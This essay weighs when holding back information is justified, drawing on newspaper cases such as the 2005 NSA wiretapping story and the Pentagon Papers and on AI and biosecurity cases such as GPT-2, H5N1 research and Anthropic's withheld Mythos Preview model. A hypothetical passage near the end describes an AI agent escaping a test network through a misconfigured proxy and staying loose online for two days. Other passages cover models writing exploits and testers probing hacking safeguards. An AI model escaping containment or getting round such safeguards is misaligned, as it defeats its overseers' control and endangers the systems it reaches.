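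The delays that are easiest to defend were tied to an event that would end them, whether a speech, a raid or a prisoner's escape. No such event would make it safe to identify the drone base or the countries that hosted the prisons, so editors waited for officials to change their minds or for a rival to publish.

An AI company that says nothing for a day while a hacked firm locks out an intruder is in roughly the same position as the Times in 1962. The company can name the people it is protecting and say when they will be safe. A company that hides a dangerous capability because legislators might restrict its product is closer to the officials who worried about Saudi opinion. Many real cases will involve both motives, as Kennedy's did, and then it helps to ask whether the delay would still make sense if the company had nothing to lose from the news.

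### The secrets that stayed secret

These seven cases are a poor sample of held stories. Bob Garfield, who interviewed Kornbluh in 2005, referred to "hundreds of other such negotiations" between officials and news organisations. That was a broadcaster's passing estimate, but even if it is several times too high, the public knows about only a small share of them. If officials persuade an editor to drop a story and no one else reports it, the public can't judge whether dropping it was justified.

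The missing cases could make editors look better or worse than they are. Suppose editors agree to 100 requests, 90 for good reasons and 10 for bad ones. The good ones are mostly routine, so the public hears of only 9, but newsroom quarrels expose 5 of the bad ones. More than a third of the known cases are then bad, although the true figure is one in ten. Suppose instead that editors proudly reveal 45 of the good ones once the danger has passed, and only one of the bad ones leaks. Then only one known case in 46 is bad. Nobody has the figures to say which example is closer to the truth, so we can't tell from the press record how often editors hold stories wrongly.

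The judgments of these cases may also be biased, because most come from journalists, some of whom took part. Columbia Journalism Review, which assesses the press, admitted that senior members of its staff had known about Rohde's kidnapping and kept quiet. Editor & Publisher, the trade magazine that published Strupp's article on the controversy, had also known and kept quiet. Hoyt and Sullivan both worked for the paper they were judging, though Sullivan ruled against it. Journalists may be too kind to colleagues who protected one of their own and too hard on editors who gave up a scoop. Outside the profession, the people who know the most are usually the officials who asked for silence.

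The record of held stories is more useful for checking the reasons given for a delay than for counting how delays turned out. Outsiders can see whether the people who asked for a delay kept to the date they first gave, whether other outlets had already published the secret, and whether three newspapers' accounts of the same request agree. They could learn much more if someone recorded each decision to withhold when it was made, including the ones that worked. Historians of the press seem to have no such list. Navaie's proposed public log would create one for AI safety research, if researchers also entered the decisions nobody would otherwise discover.

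## Whether officials' warnings of harm came true

An official's warning that a story will cause harm can be tested only if the story comes out anyway. This happened with the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the New York Times's story on wiretapping in 2005, and the story on international bank transactions in 2006. Officials predicted serious damage each time, and people have since had at least twenty years to look for it.

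### What the New York Times had before the 2004 election

In the late summer of 2004, a source told James Risen, a reporter in the New York Times's Washington bureau, that the National Security Agency (NSA) was secretly wiretapping Americans without warrants and collecting the phone and email records of millions of people. A 1978 law required a secret court to approve such eavesdropping, but President Bush had authorised the agency to go ahead without the court's approval. A second source confirmed the story and explained how the agency tapped the switches that carry international traffic, as Risen recalls in The Intercept's *The Biggest Secret* (2018). Eric Lichtblau, who covered the Justice Department for the paper, was hearing much the same.

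By autumn the two reporters had a draft. Risen called Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, and read him the opening paragraphs. Hayden gasped, then said that whatever the agency was doing was legal and effective.

According to the film-maker Michael Kirk in The World (2014), officials told the editors that the programme was legal, that it was working, and that it was a fragile secret whose exposure might lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths in a future attack.

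Officials supported the first claim by assuring the editors that "a variety of legal checks" had satisfied everyone involved, according to WGBH (2014). Hayden supported the third by inviting Philip Taubman, the Washington bureau chief, to the agency's headquarters. There, Hayden's staff described plots they said the programme had foiled, including an Ohio man's plan to bring down the Brooklyn Bridge with blowtorches. Greenway's *Anatomy of a Secret* (2012) gives the fullest account of these meetings. The visit was off the record, so Taubman couldn't pass on the technical details to Risen and Lichtblau, the two people at the paper who knew most about the programme. They therefore had no chance to check much of the evidence for keeping it secret.

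Keller, the executive editor, made the first decision to hold the story at a meeting in New York a week or two before the election. He doubted the sources' view that the programme was illegal. Risen, running out of arguments, said that a key source might take the story to another paper. Keller then began to suspect that the source wanted to hurt Bush, and said he wouldn't let anyone push him into publishing before the vote. Risen pointed out that holding the story would affect the election too.

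The reporters tried again after the election, and Taubman turned them down in mid-December. He thought the reporting still had gaps, and he believed the warnings. Keller later said that when someone gives you such access and "says lives will be at risk, you take them seriously".

### What changed by December 2005

Officials had falsely told Keller and Taubman that the NSA collected only records of who had contacted whom, and that it didn't listen to calls or read emails without a warrant. Risen and Lichtblau took some time to persuade their editors that this was untrue, and Keller says he started to change his mind once he realised that the administration had misled him.

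A source also told Lichtblau that some officials were afraid of prosecution, and the reporters learned that senior administration officials had argued fiercely about whether parts of the programme were legal. In March 2004 James Comey, the deputy attorney general, and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, had nearly resigned over the issue, and Bush had then changed parts of the programme. Comey met the reporters after the election. He admitted to some qualms and asked them not to publish, but he didn't mention that he had nearly resigned. So the claim that everyone was satisfied was at best true only after this dispute, which the officials left out.

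Meanwhile, Risen had put the story in a book, *State of War*, due out in January 2006. Jill Abramson, the managing editor, says she told Keller that the editors would "look like idiots" if they were still holding the story by then. Taubman read the manuscript in the publisher's office in New York, after agreeing not to take notes, and then recommended publication. If his superiors refused, he was ready to support their decision and then resign.

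Keller told WGBH that the book put the subject "squarely on the table" but didn't decide the question. Lichtblau told Margaret Sullivan that the book was "the driving force", as quoted in emptywheel's *Drone Strikes on the NYT's Claim to Have Improved*. Keller could be right that the new reporting mattered more to him. But the book would have been a good reason to publish even if the reporters had found nothing new, because withholding a secret in December protects very little if it is certain to come out in January.

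The White House made its last attempt on 5 December 2005, when Bush met Keller, Taubman and the paper's publisher, Arthur Sulzberger, in the Oval Office. In Frontline's *The New York Times' NSA wiretapping story*, Keller recalls Bush saying that if there was another attack and Congress wanted an explanation, "you should be sitting beside us at the table". Keller took this to mean the newspaper would have blood on its hands.

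Hayden then spent more than twenty minutes describing the programme. Sulzberger found the list of foiled plots "stunningly unconvincing", and thought he saw Bush smile faintly when Hayden brought up the Brooklyn Bridge. Sulzberger told Greenway that he had asked to speak to three or four other people about whether the programme was legal, and that nobody called him back. Hayden doesn't remember the request.

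Neither Keller nor Sulzberger changed his mind, but the paper waited for more meetings that the White House wanted. Then a source told Lichtblau that the White House had considered asking a court to block the story. Hayden says this was never going to happen. The editors published online on the evening of 15 December, more than thirteen months after they first decided to wait, and left out some details that officials thought terrorists could use.

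### How people judged the delay

The article said only that the paper had waited "a year". Keller didn't mention the book when he explained why the paper published after all. He said, according to The Seattle Times' *Timing, book raise questions*, that the reporters had a fuller picture of the doubts inside the government, and that the paper was satisfied it could tell the story without exposing methods that weren't already on the public record.

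Byron Calame, then the paper's public editor, sent Keller and Sulzberger 28 questions about the delay. Neither answered, and in a January 2006 column Calame called the paper's explanation "woefully inadequate". Columbia Journalism Review noted that he had 35 unanswered questions by the end of the column.

In August Keller finally told Calame that drafts had existed weeks before the election and that "the climactic discussion" about publishing took place on the eve of the vote. Keller said fairness was one reason for waiting, and Calame agreed that a candidate should have several days to a week to answer a damaging article. Salon's *What the Times knew, and when it knew it* replied that the paper owed fairness to its readers, who were deciding whether to re-elect the man who had ordered the surveillance.

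Salon's reply is persuasive, and the dates also weaken the fairness argument. If the meeting took place a week or two before the vote, as Risen remembers, Bush could still have had most of the week that Calame thought he deserved. The argument also doesn't explain why the paper held the story for another year after the vote. Joseph Lelyveld, Keller's predecessor, sympathised with the original decision but asked why the story hadn't appeared in early 2005.

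The delay in publishing did harm that people could see at the time. Throughout 2005, Congress debated whether to renew the Patriot Act, which had widened the government's surveillance powers. Lichtblau had to cover hearings on how to balance security against privacy while knowing that Bush had already settled part of that question in secret. The story ran on the day the Senate was due to vote, and angry senators forced a delay in renewing the law.

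When Sullivan revisited the decision in November 2013, Hayden told her that he couldn't prove the wiretapping stories had harmed national security, "then or now". EFF, a digital rights group that was suing over the surveillance, called this an important admission and said it hoped Hayden would revise his more exaggerated statements.

Taubman told Sullivan that he would have decided differently if he had known how much more surveillance was taking place. Keller, however, told Risen that he was "pretty comfortable" with both decisions, to hold the story and later to publish it. He argues that in 2004 the country and the newspaper were still shaken by the attacks of September 2001, and that the paper had less evidence then that the programme was illegal.

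It is fair to judge Keller by what he knew in 2004. Lichtblau believes the reporters had all the important elements of the story then. Neil Lewis, who used to cover legal affairs for the paper, told WGBH that the programme broke the law on its face, and that any independent lawyer would have said so if the editors had asked. The 1978 law was public, so the editors could have asked about a hypothetical case without revealing any secret.

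Risen still thinks the paper should have published the story in 2004, but he gives the editors credit for running it because other papers might never have done so. He had some evidence for this from during the dispute, when he secretly asked another national news organisation for a job and offered to bring a major story with him. A senior editor there said that it would never publish over White House objections on national security grounds.

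The delay also led Edward Snowden to take his NSA documents to other newspapers in 2013. Baquet, who became executive editor the following year, said he was now "much, much, much more skeptical" of such requests. He regretted leaving out details a few times because of ominous warnings about things that turned out to be smaller than officials had suggested.

### What happened to the three claims

People still disagree about whether the programme was legal. Hayden maintains that it was. Congress made most of it legal in 2008, which some critics saw as legalising a crime after the people responsible had been caught.

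There is better evidence on whether the surveillance programme worked. The government's own watchdogs, the Offices of Inspectors General, reviewed it in their *Unclassified Report On The President's Surveillance Program* (2009). Most of the intelligence officials they interviewed "had difficulty citing specific instances" in which the programme had directly contributed to a success against terrorism. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's work. The CIA's inspector general couldn't reach a conclusion because the agency hadn't routinely recorded whether the programme's reports helped.

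The same inspectors did, however, find several cases in which the programme may have contributed to a success, though the details are classified. Many FBI staff thought its leads were worth following, even though most led nowhere. Hayden said it would almost certainly have identified two of the September 2001 hijackers. Officials had made a stronger claim to the editors, that the programme was the crown jewel of American counterterrorism.

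The warning about lives is the hardest to judge. No attack that killed hundreds of thousands followed publication. But Hayden told Greenway that "it is impossible to measure phone calls that you didn't intercept". His later admission to Sullivan that he couldn't prove any harm is consistent with this, because he didn't say that there was none.

### Eleven secrets from 1971

The Pentagon Papers are a better test, because the government listed its predictions and the documents are now public. In June 1971, Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case before the Supreme Court, gave the justices a secret brief with 11 claims about the damage that publication would do. He had proposed direct and immediate damage to national security as the standard.

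The National Security Archive's *The Secret Briefs and the Secret Evidence* compares each claim with the documents. Three of the claims concerned the volumes on secret peace talks. No newspaper could have published these volumes, because Ellsberg had kept them back to avoid giving the government an excuse to break off negotiations. The claims would have been weak even if he had leaked them. Griswold, for example, feared that insults in the volumes would offend America's allies in the war. In more than 1,000 pages, the Archive's researchers found five references to Australia, two to South Korea and one to Thailand, none derogatory.

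Other claims were out of date. Officials described 1961 plans for an alliance to block part of Laos as "continuing military plans", although by 1971 American law prohibited sending ground troops there. The government later published those plans in full. It also cut a footnote about Soviet weapons from one page of its own edition but printed an identical note on another. Griswold warned that the papers identified CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia, but nearly all the CIA officers they named were well-known senior officials, and the one undercover officer had already left the agency.

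The National Security Archive campaigns for openness, and some of its replies are guesses too, such as its suggestion that publishing an American ambassador's cable probably raised the Russians' opinion of him. But Griswold came round to much the same view as the Archive. *Erwin Griswold* (Gerard, 2009) reports that, while in private practice, he wrote in the Washington Post that the release had posed no threat and that the public should be sceptical when the government demands secrecy.

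Griswold doesn't seem to have been lying in 1971. The Justice Department decided to go to court before it knew exactly what the papers contained (Sachs 1996), and the government told the judges that it didn't know which volumes had leaked. The Supreme Court ruled only fifteen days after the government first sued, and Justice Harlan, in an opinion excerpted in *The Pentagon Papers Case*, complained that his colleagues had been "almost irresponsibly feverish". A lawyer with so little time and information will naturally warn about anything that might turn out to be dangerous.

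Leslie Gelb, who had directed the study, made the same mistake even though he was not trying to win a case. He believed at the time that publishing it would make negotiating with North Vietnam harder. He later called the study an invaluable source on how government works, and said that his judgment had suffered because the project was "my baby".

### The story that Calame turned against

The banking story is the best example for those who think the press should heed such warnings more often. It concerned Swift, a Belgian-based cooperative whose network carries messages about money transfers between banks. According to The New York Times' *Bank Data Sifted in Secret by U.S. to Block Terror*, officials told the newspaper that exposing the programme could make it less effective, and they found current and former officials from both parties to vouch for its value.

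Calame defended the decision to publish in a column on 2 July 2006. In a column on 22 October, which *Disclosing Secrets* (Rosenzweig, 2013) quotes at length, he wrote that the paper should not have run the story, though he still thought it was a close call. He now gave more weight to the programme's apparent legality in the United States and to the lack of any evidence that officials had misused anyone's private data. He feared that he had sided with the paper as the underdog because of the Bush administration's "vicious criticism" of it.

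Neither fact concerns whether publication did harm. Calame noted in the same column that the programme had apparently continued to function. Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one* reports that Swift told the New York Times it was "very resolute" in its commitment and had not discussed withdrawing. The programme may still have become less useful if terrorists moved their money in other ways. But Calame changed his mind because he thought the story had done less good than he first believed, not because the warning had come true.

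An editor has to weigh the good a story would do against the harm it might do, multiplied by the chance of that harm. The wiretapping warning was probably exaggerated, and the story exposed a programme that may well have been illegal, so publishing it is easy to defend. The banking warning may also have been exaggerated, but if the story exposed nothing wrong, even a small chance of harm could outweigh the benefit.

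Calame's first fact is also weaker than it sounds. Belgian and European privacy authorities concluded that Swift had broken European data protection rules, though Swift disputed both opinions. European readers therefore had a better reason to want the story than Americans did. But members of a White House civil liberties panel said after a classified briefing that they were impressed by the privacy controls.

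The earlier warning also seems to have affected this decision. According to WGBH, some colleagues of Risen and Lichtblau thought the government had a stronger case this time, but the newspaper no longer wanted to cooperate. Risen writes that the editors, embarrassed about the wiretapping story, pushed the reporters hard to produce this one, and that he briefly wanted to delay it himself. Officials may have had good reasons for secrecy in 2006, but their earlier misleading claims about the NSA made those reasons harder to believe.

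### Why the record is so hard to read

Outsiders often can't tell whether the harm that officials predicted has occurred. Terrorists don't make it public when they stop using a telephone, and an agency that notices may keep quiet to avoid confirming what it has lost.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a warning is correct. You then publish, and years later nobody has seen any harm. If real harm would have come to public notice nine times in ten, the chance that the warning was correct falls to

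(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

But if the public would have noticed the harm only one time in five, the 0.1 becomes 0.8 and the chance is still about 44%, so years without visible harm are almost no evidence against the warning.

The most dramatic warnings are the easiest to check, because everyone would have noticed an attack that killed hundreds of thousands. Twenty years have passed without one, which is strong evidence against that prediction but hardly any against the more modest claim that the NSA would lose some useful calls. Bush's remark about sitting beside him before Congress is even harder to check, because he was only saying who should share the blame if an attack came.

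A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. The New York Times left some technical details out of its wiretapping story because officials objected to them. If those details were the dangerous parts, the officials were right about them, and the published story was harmless because the paper cut them. Critics who cite the lack of harm usually overlook these cuts.

In other cases, a secret operation is disrupted before anything is published. In late 2002 Risen learned that the CIA was holding al-Qaeda suspects in a secret prison in Thailand, and officials persuaded his paper to drop the story. A 2014 Senate report found that the CIA decided to close the prison partly because a major newspaper knew about it. If the paper had run the story, people would probably have blamed publication for the closure.

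Sincere officials can also warn too often. Jack Goldsmith, a senior Justice Department lawyer, recalled that the White House received a list every morning of every threat against the country from the previous 24 hours. In 2004 he told David Addington, the vice president's counsel, that the administration couldn't lawfully carry out a counterterrorism measure. Addington replied that "the blood of the hundred thousand people who die in the next attack" would be on Goldsmith's hands (quoted in Stone 2018). The New York Times received nearly the same warning, but Addington gave his privately to a colleague, so he wasn't just trying to manage the press. People who read such lists every day and expect to be blamed for any attack they miss will probably see danger in most disclosures.

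Some of the same officials may have had worse motives. If those who ran the wiretapping feared prosecution, they had a personal reason to want it kept secret. An editor can't easily tell a self-interested warning from one like Addington's, since the officials giving them would sound equally alarmed.

### How much a warning should count

A warning is much more believable if the officials who give it rarely object to harmless stories. Suppose reporters have 100 secret stories, ten that would do serious harm and 90 that would only embarrass someone. Officials object to nine of the ten dangerous stories and 54 of the 90 harmless ones. Nine of their 63 warnings, or 14%, are correct, which is barely more than the 10% an editor would have guessed without a warning. If they had objected to just nine of the harmless stories, half of their warnings would be correct.

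Nobody knows the true figures, but Risen's experience suggests that officials weren't very selective. By late 2004 he thought the Bush administration had "cried wolf too many times to be credible". Lelyveld tried to screen out weak requests by considering only those from the head of an agency, on the theory that busy people wouldn't call about trivia. That probably removes some bad requests. But the president himself made the wiretapping request, so the rank of the person asking shows that officials care about a secret without showing why they do.

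Even a 14% chance may justify waiting if the harm would be terrible. The editor therefore has to find out more about the particular warning. An AI company can do the same when an employee or a government says a finding is too dangerous to publish.

The most useful thing to check about a warning is how specific it is. Griswold's brief gave page numbers for many of its claims, so people could check them and find them weak. An official who warns only that "lives will be at risk" hasn't identified whose lives or which sentence endangers them. A company should expect anyone who wants to withhold a document to mark the dangerous passages. If they can't, they may be objecting to passages that are embarrassing rather than dangerous.

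Anyone who warns of harm should also explain how it would happen, as Navaie's form for withholding research requires. John McLaughlin, a former deputy director of the CIA, gave the best explanation of how the wiretapping story would cause harm. He told Frontline that terrorists inside the United States had relied on American legal limits for protection, and would learn from the story that those limits no longer held. That is plausible, but when the interviewer asked for empirical evidence that al-Qaeda had changed its behaviour, McLaughlin could only describe how terrorists generally act.

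Editors also need to know what is already public. Defenders of the wiretapping and banking stories said that terrorists already assumed the government was watching them. Critics replied that a newspaper can't repeatedly call something secret on its front page and then say that everybody knew about it. Calame admitted that this criticism of the banking story had embarrassed him.

The contradiction mostly goes away if you divide the wiretapping story into three parts. Terrorists knew that America listened to telephone calls. Hardly anyone knew that it did so without warrants, which mattered a great deal to voters but perhaps only a little to terrorists. Fewer still knew how the NSA used the telephone companies' switches. The agency had the most reason to protect that part, and McLaughlin thought a follow-up article about the switches revealed more than the original story had.

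Finally, has anyone without a stake in the answer checked the warning? The editors heard from many supporters of the wiretapping programme, including Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, but nearly all of them had learned about it from the administration. Philip Heymann, a law professor and former deputy attorney general, suggested to Greenway that a third party, perhaps a judge, could decide the hardest cases. An editor who insists on making the decision himself, as Keller does, can still ask an outsider for advice, as Sulzberger tried to do in the Oval Office.

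In a hypothetical case, an AI company's agent escapes from a test network through a badly configured proxy, a program that passes traffic in and out. The agent spends two days on the open internet before anyone notices. The head of security wants to keep the incident secret because publishing it would help attackers.

| Question | The first answer | What colleagues find when they ask for more |
|---|---|---|
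| How specific is the warning? | The whole incident is sensitive | Two paragraphs explain how the agent got past the proxy |
| By what path would harm come? | Attackers would copy the method | It works only on networks with the same proxy and the same setting, which the maker can fix in a month |
| What is already public? | Nothing | A conference talk described the setting last year, but not how to exploit it |
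| Who else has checked? | The security team | An outside evaluator agrees about the two paragraphs and sees no danger in the rest |

The head of security was right that publishing the two paragraphs could do harm, but wrong about the rest. The company can withhold those paragraphs until the proxy's maker releases a fix, and still disclose that its staff took two days to notice the escape.

If the company keeps a log like the one Navaie proposes, it should also record what harm it expects from publication, how likely that harm is and where signs of it would appear, then check those predictions a year later. Most of the people who warned the newspapers never had to compare their predictions with what happened.

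## Whether withholding technical knowledge keeps it from others

Even when a warning about dangerous knowledge is correct, keeping that knowledge secret can be useless if other people are about to work it out. Security researchers have tried to count how often two people independently find the same software flaw, but nobody has comparable counts for weapon designs, laboratory methods or new AI abilities. The evidence for these comes from a few cases in which someone withheld technical knowledge and outsiders could see when others caught up.

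### A bomb article made from open sources

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wrote the article on the hydrogen bomb that Bostrom and colleagues used to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. He read encyclopaedias and unclassified government reports, toured weapons factories and questioned scientists. By early 1979 he had put together an account of the bomb's general principle for *The Progressive*. A draft that the magazine had sent out for checking reached the Department of Energy, and in March the government sued.

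Its lawyers relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which they said made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it existed, even if a private citizen had worked it out. They also argued that Morland had created a danger by combining pieces of information, even if each piece was already public. Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, and that wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war.

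The ban lasted six months. While the magazine appealed, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports containing much of the same information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. They were there because someone had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator. The *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed the letter on 16 September 1979. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

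The lawsuit may well have spread the secret further than the article alone would have. Readers of a small political magazine couldn't have known whether an amateur had got the physics right. Once the government sued to stop him, they could guess that he was broadly correct, and people like Hansen had a reason to investigate.

Nobody has shown that any country used the article to build a hydrogen bomb. This is only weak evidence that publication was harmless, since a weapons programme would be unlikely to disclose that it had used the article. But a country that wants a hydrogen bomb first needs a working fission bomb, rare materials and many engineers. A country with all of those could probably work out the design itself, as one freelance writer had, so secrecy was keeping the design from very few people who could have used it.

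### A flu paper without its methods

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work.

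The board wanted the full papers to go to scientists who had a good reason to see them, but no organisation existed to decide who qualified. American laws on export control and freedom of information also made a private list of recipients hard to run. Health officials in countries where the virus was circulating had a strong claim to be on the list, especially as countries had agreed only that year to share virus samples in return for some of the benefits. But each laboratory added to the list increased the risk of a leak. Fouchier had also described his main findings at a conference in Malta that September, before the board made its request.

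In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. It now thought the papers were less immediately useful to an attacker than it had feared, and more useful to people watching for dangerous strains in the wild. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

Because the board gave up, no one learned whether the methods would have stayed secret. Some virologists argued that a competent laboratory could have repeated the work from the conclusions alone, which the board had always been willing to publish. The more useful lesson is that it is very hard to set up a system for sharing dangerous papers while two journals are waiting to print them. Thirteen years later, IBBIS is addressing the same problem by vetting people who want the data from the Microsoft-led protein study.

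### The text generator that came out in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible prose. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk, so it published a paper and a much smaller version of the model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

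Others built their own copies before then. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full model and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and his copy turned out to be weaker than the original. In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Within days Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two researchers from Brown University, released a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that anyone else with a modest budget could do the same. Leahy's decision to withhold his copy had delayed a public one by a little over two months.

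When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, and the fear looks exaggerated for GPT-2 itself, whose prose now seems clumsy. But later models did make it cheap to produce spam and fake articles in bulk, so OpenAI was right about the danger but expected it too soon. Defenders could also do little with the extra time. Researchers built software to detect GPT-2's writing, but they couldn't stop readers from being fooled the way a patch fixes a software flaw.

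### What Anthropic showed in April, and what it kept

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, was running Anthropic seven years later when it withheld a much more capable model. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of 7 April, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days.

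Anthropic was fairly open about what the model could do. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the tests and gave technical accounts of some flaws that maintainers had already fixed. One experiment used flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since repaired. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though against a test version of the browser that lacked some of its usual defences.

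Carlini and colleagues also wrote that Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model to do this. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. So there was no special technique to hide, and any developer whose models became good enough at programming could expect much the same result. Anthropic could withhold its own model from the public, but that wouldn't stop rivals from building a similar one.

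In the April post, Carlini and colleagues listed 15 hashes instead of details for flaws that nobody had fixed yet. Each hash was computed from a report or a working demonstration, and they promised to publish the document behind each one no later than 135 days after telling the maintainers. Anyone could copy the hashes on the day they appeared, so their date is more reliable than the dates in Anthropic's later ledger. But a hash proves nothing about a document until the document is published, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files could be empty.

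Fifteen documents also can't establish that there were thousands of serious flaws. For that claim, Anthropic offered a sample of 198 of the model's reports, in which its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time. Outsiders could test the ratings once the ledger began to reveal details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for a security company that sells information about such flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data. The flaws were mostly real, but probably less severe on average than the announcement implied.

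### How large the jump was

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect asked people to trust it.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent research group's review of the public evidence, helps to settle this because it separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploits, the group combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the steady improvement of earlier models since the start of 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government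 body that tests models, also found a step up over earlier models in its own trials, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The evidence about finding flaws is much weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's partners had just received up to $100 million worth of credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. Mythos Preview also found little in curl, a heavily checked library whose maintainers had already used other AI tools on it. Of the five problems it reported, only one was a real security flaw, and it was minor. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws may be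 mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and ranks flaws better.

Schneier may therefore be largely right about finding flaws, but his criticism doesn't address the stronger evidence about exploits. If models that anyone could use in April were already good at finding flaws, withholding Mythos Preview mainly kept people from turning those flaws into attacks.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic had said it would end its restriction once it had safeguards good enough to block the most dangerous requests. On 22 May it wrote that no company, including itself, had such safeguards yet. Eighteen days later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

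According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around these safeguards and found none, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief trial. Selected defenders received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards in May, but outsiders had little way to tell what had changed in those 18 days.

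On the day of the April announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for a small set of companies. The date when a developer releases an equally capable open-weight model matters more than the date when a rival catches up, because anyone can download such a model, modify it and remove its safeguards.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail leading closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave open and closed models the same tests and looked for pairs that did equally well. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. Epoch AI estimates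 that the gap in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

AISI warned that its estimate might not hold for the jump that Mythos Preview represented, and in July the gap did look wider. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

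Moonshot closed most of that gap in about three months with Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it tried to limit the model's hacking ability by removing hacking material from its training data. The removal lowered the model's score on one test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the two models about equal on three new simulated networks, though neither could complete the hardest one. Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview, so a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic had withheld in April was free to download in November.

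| Who had a similar ability | From when | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with GPT-5.5, which was weaker at writing exploits | April | Under a month |
| The public, through Claude Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked | 9 June | Two months |
| Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Seven months |

Defenders who had planned by the trend would have expected 11 to 14 months before open-weight models reached Mythos Preview's level, but would have had seven. At their earlier pace, leading models would have reached that level in about November 2026, and open-weight models would have followed four to seven months later, between March and June 2027.

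The ban on Morland's article and the gap between GPT-2 and its first public copy also lasted about six months each. The similar lengths are mostly coincidence, since a judge's order caused the first delay and the price of computing caused the second. But in all three cases the secret-keeper's rivals were working from public knowledge and needed nothing the secret-keeper held.

### Time for repairs

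Defenders of the restriction say that seven months is enough time to fix a lot, and for large companies it may have been. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model.

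Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. By May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported (14%). Some asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic gave an average repair time of two weeks, but if that average covers only the flaws already fixed, it leaves out the slowest repairs.

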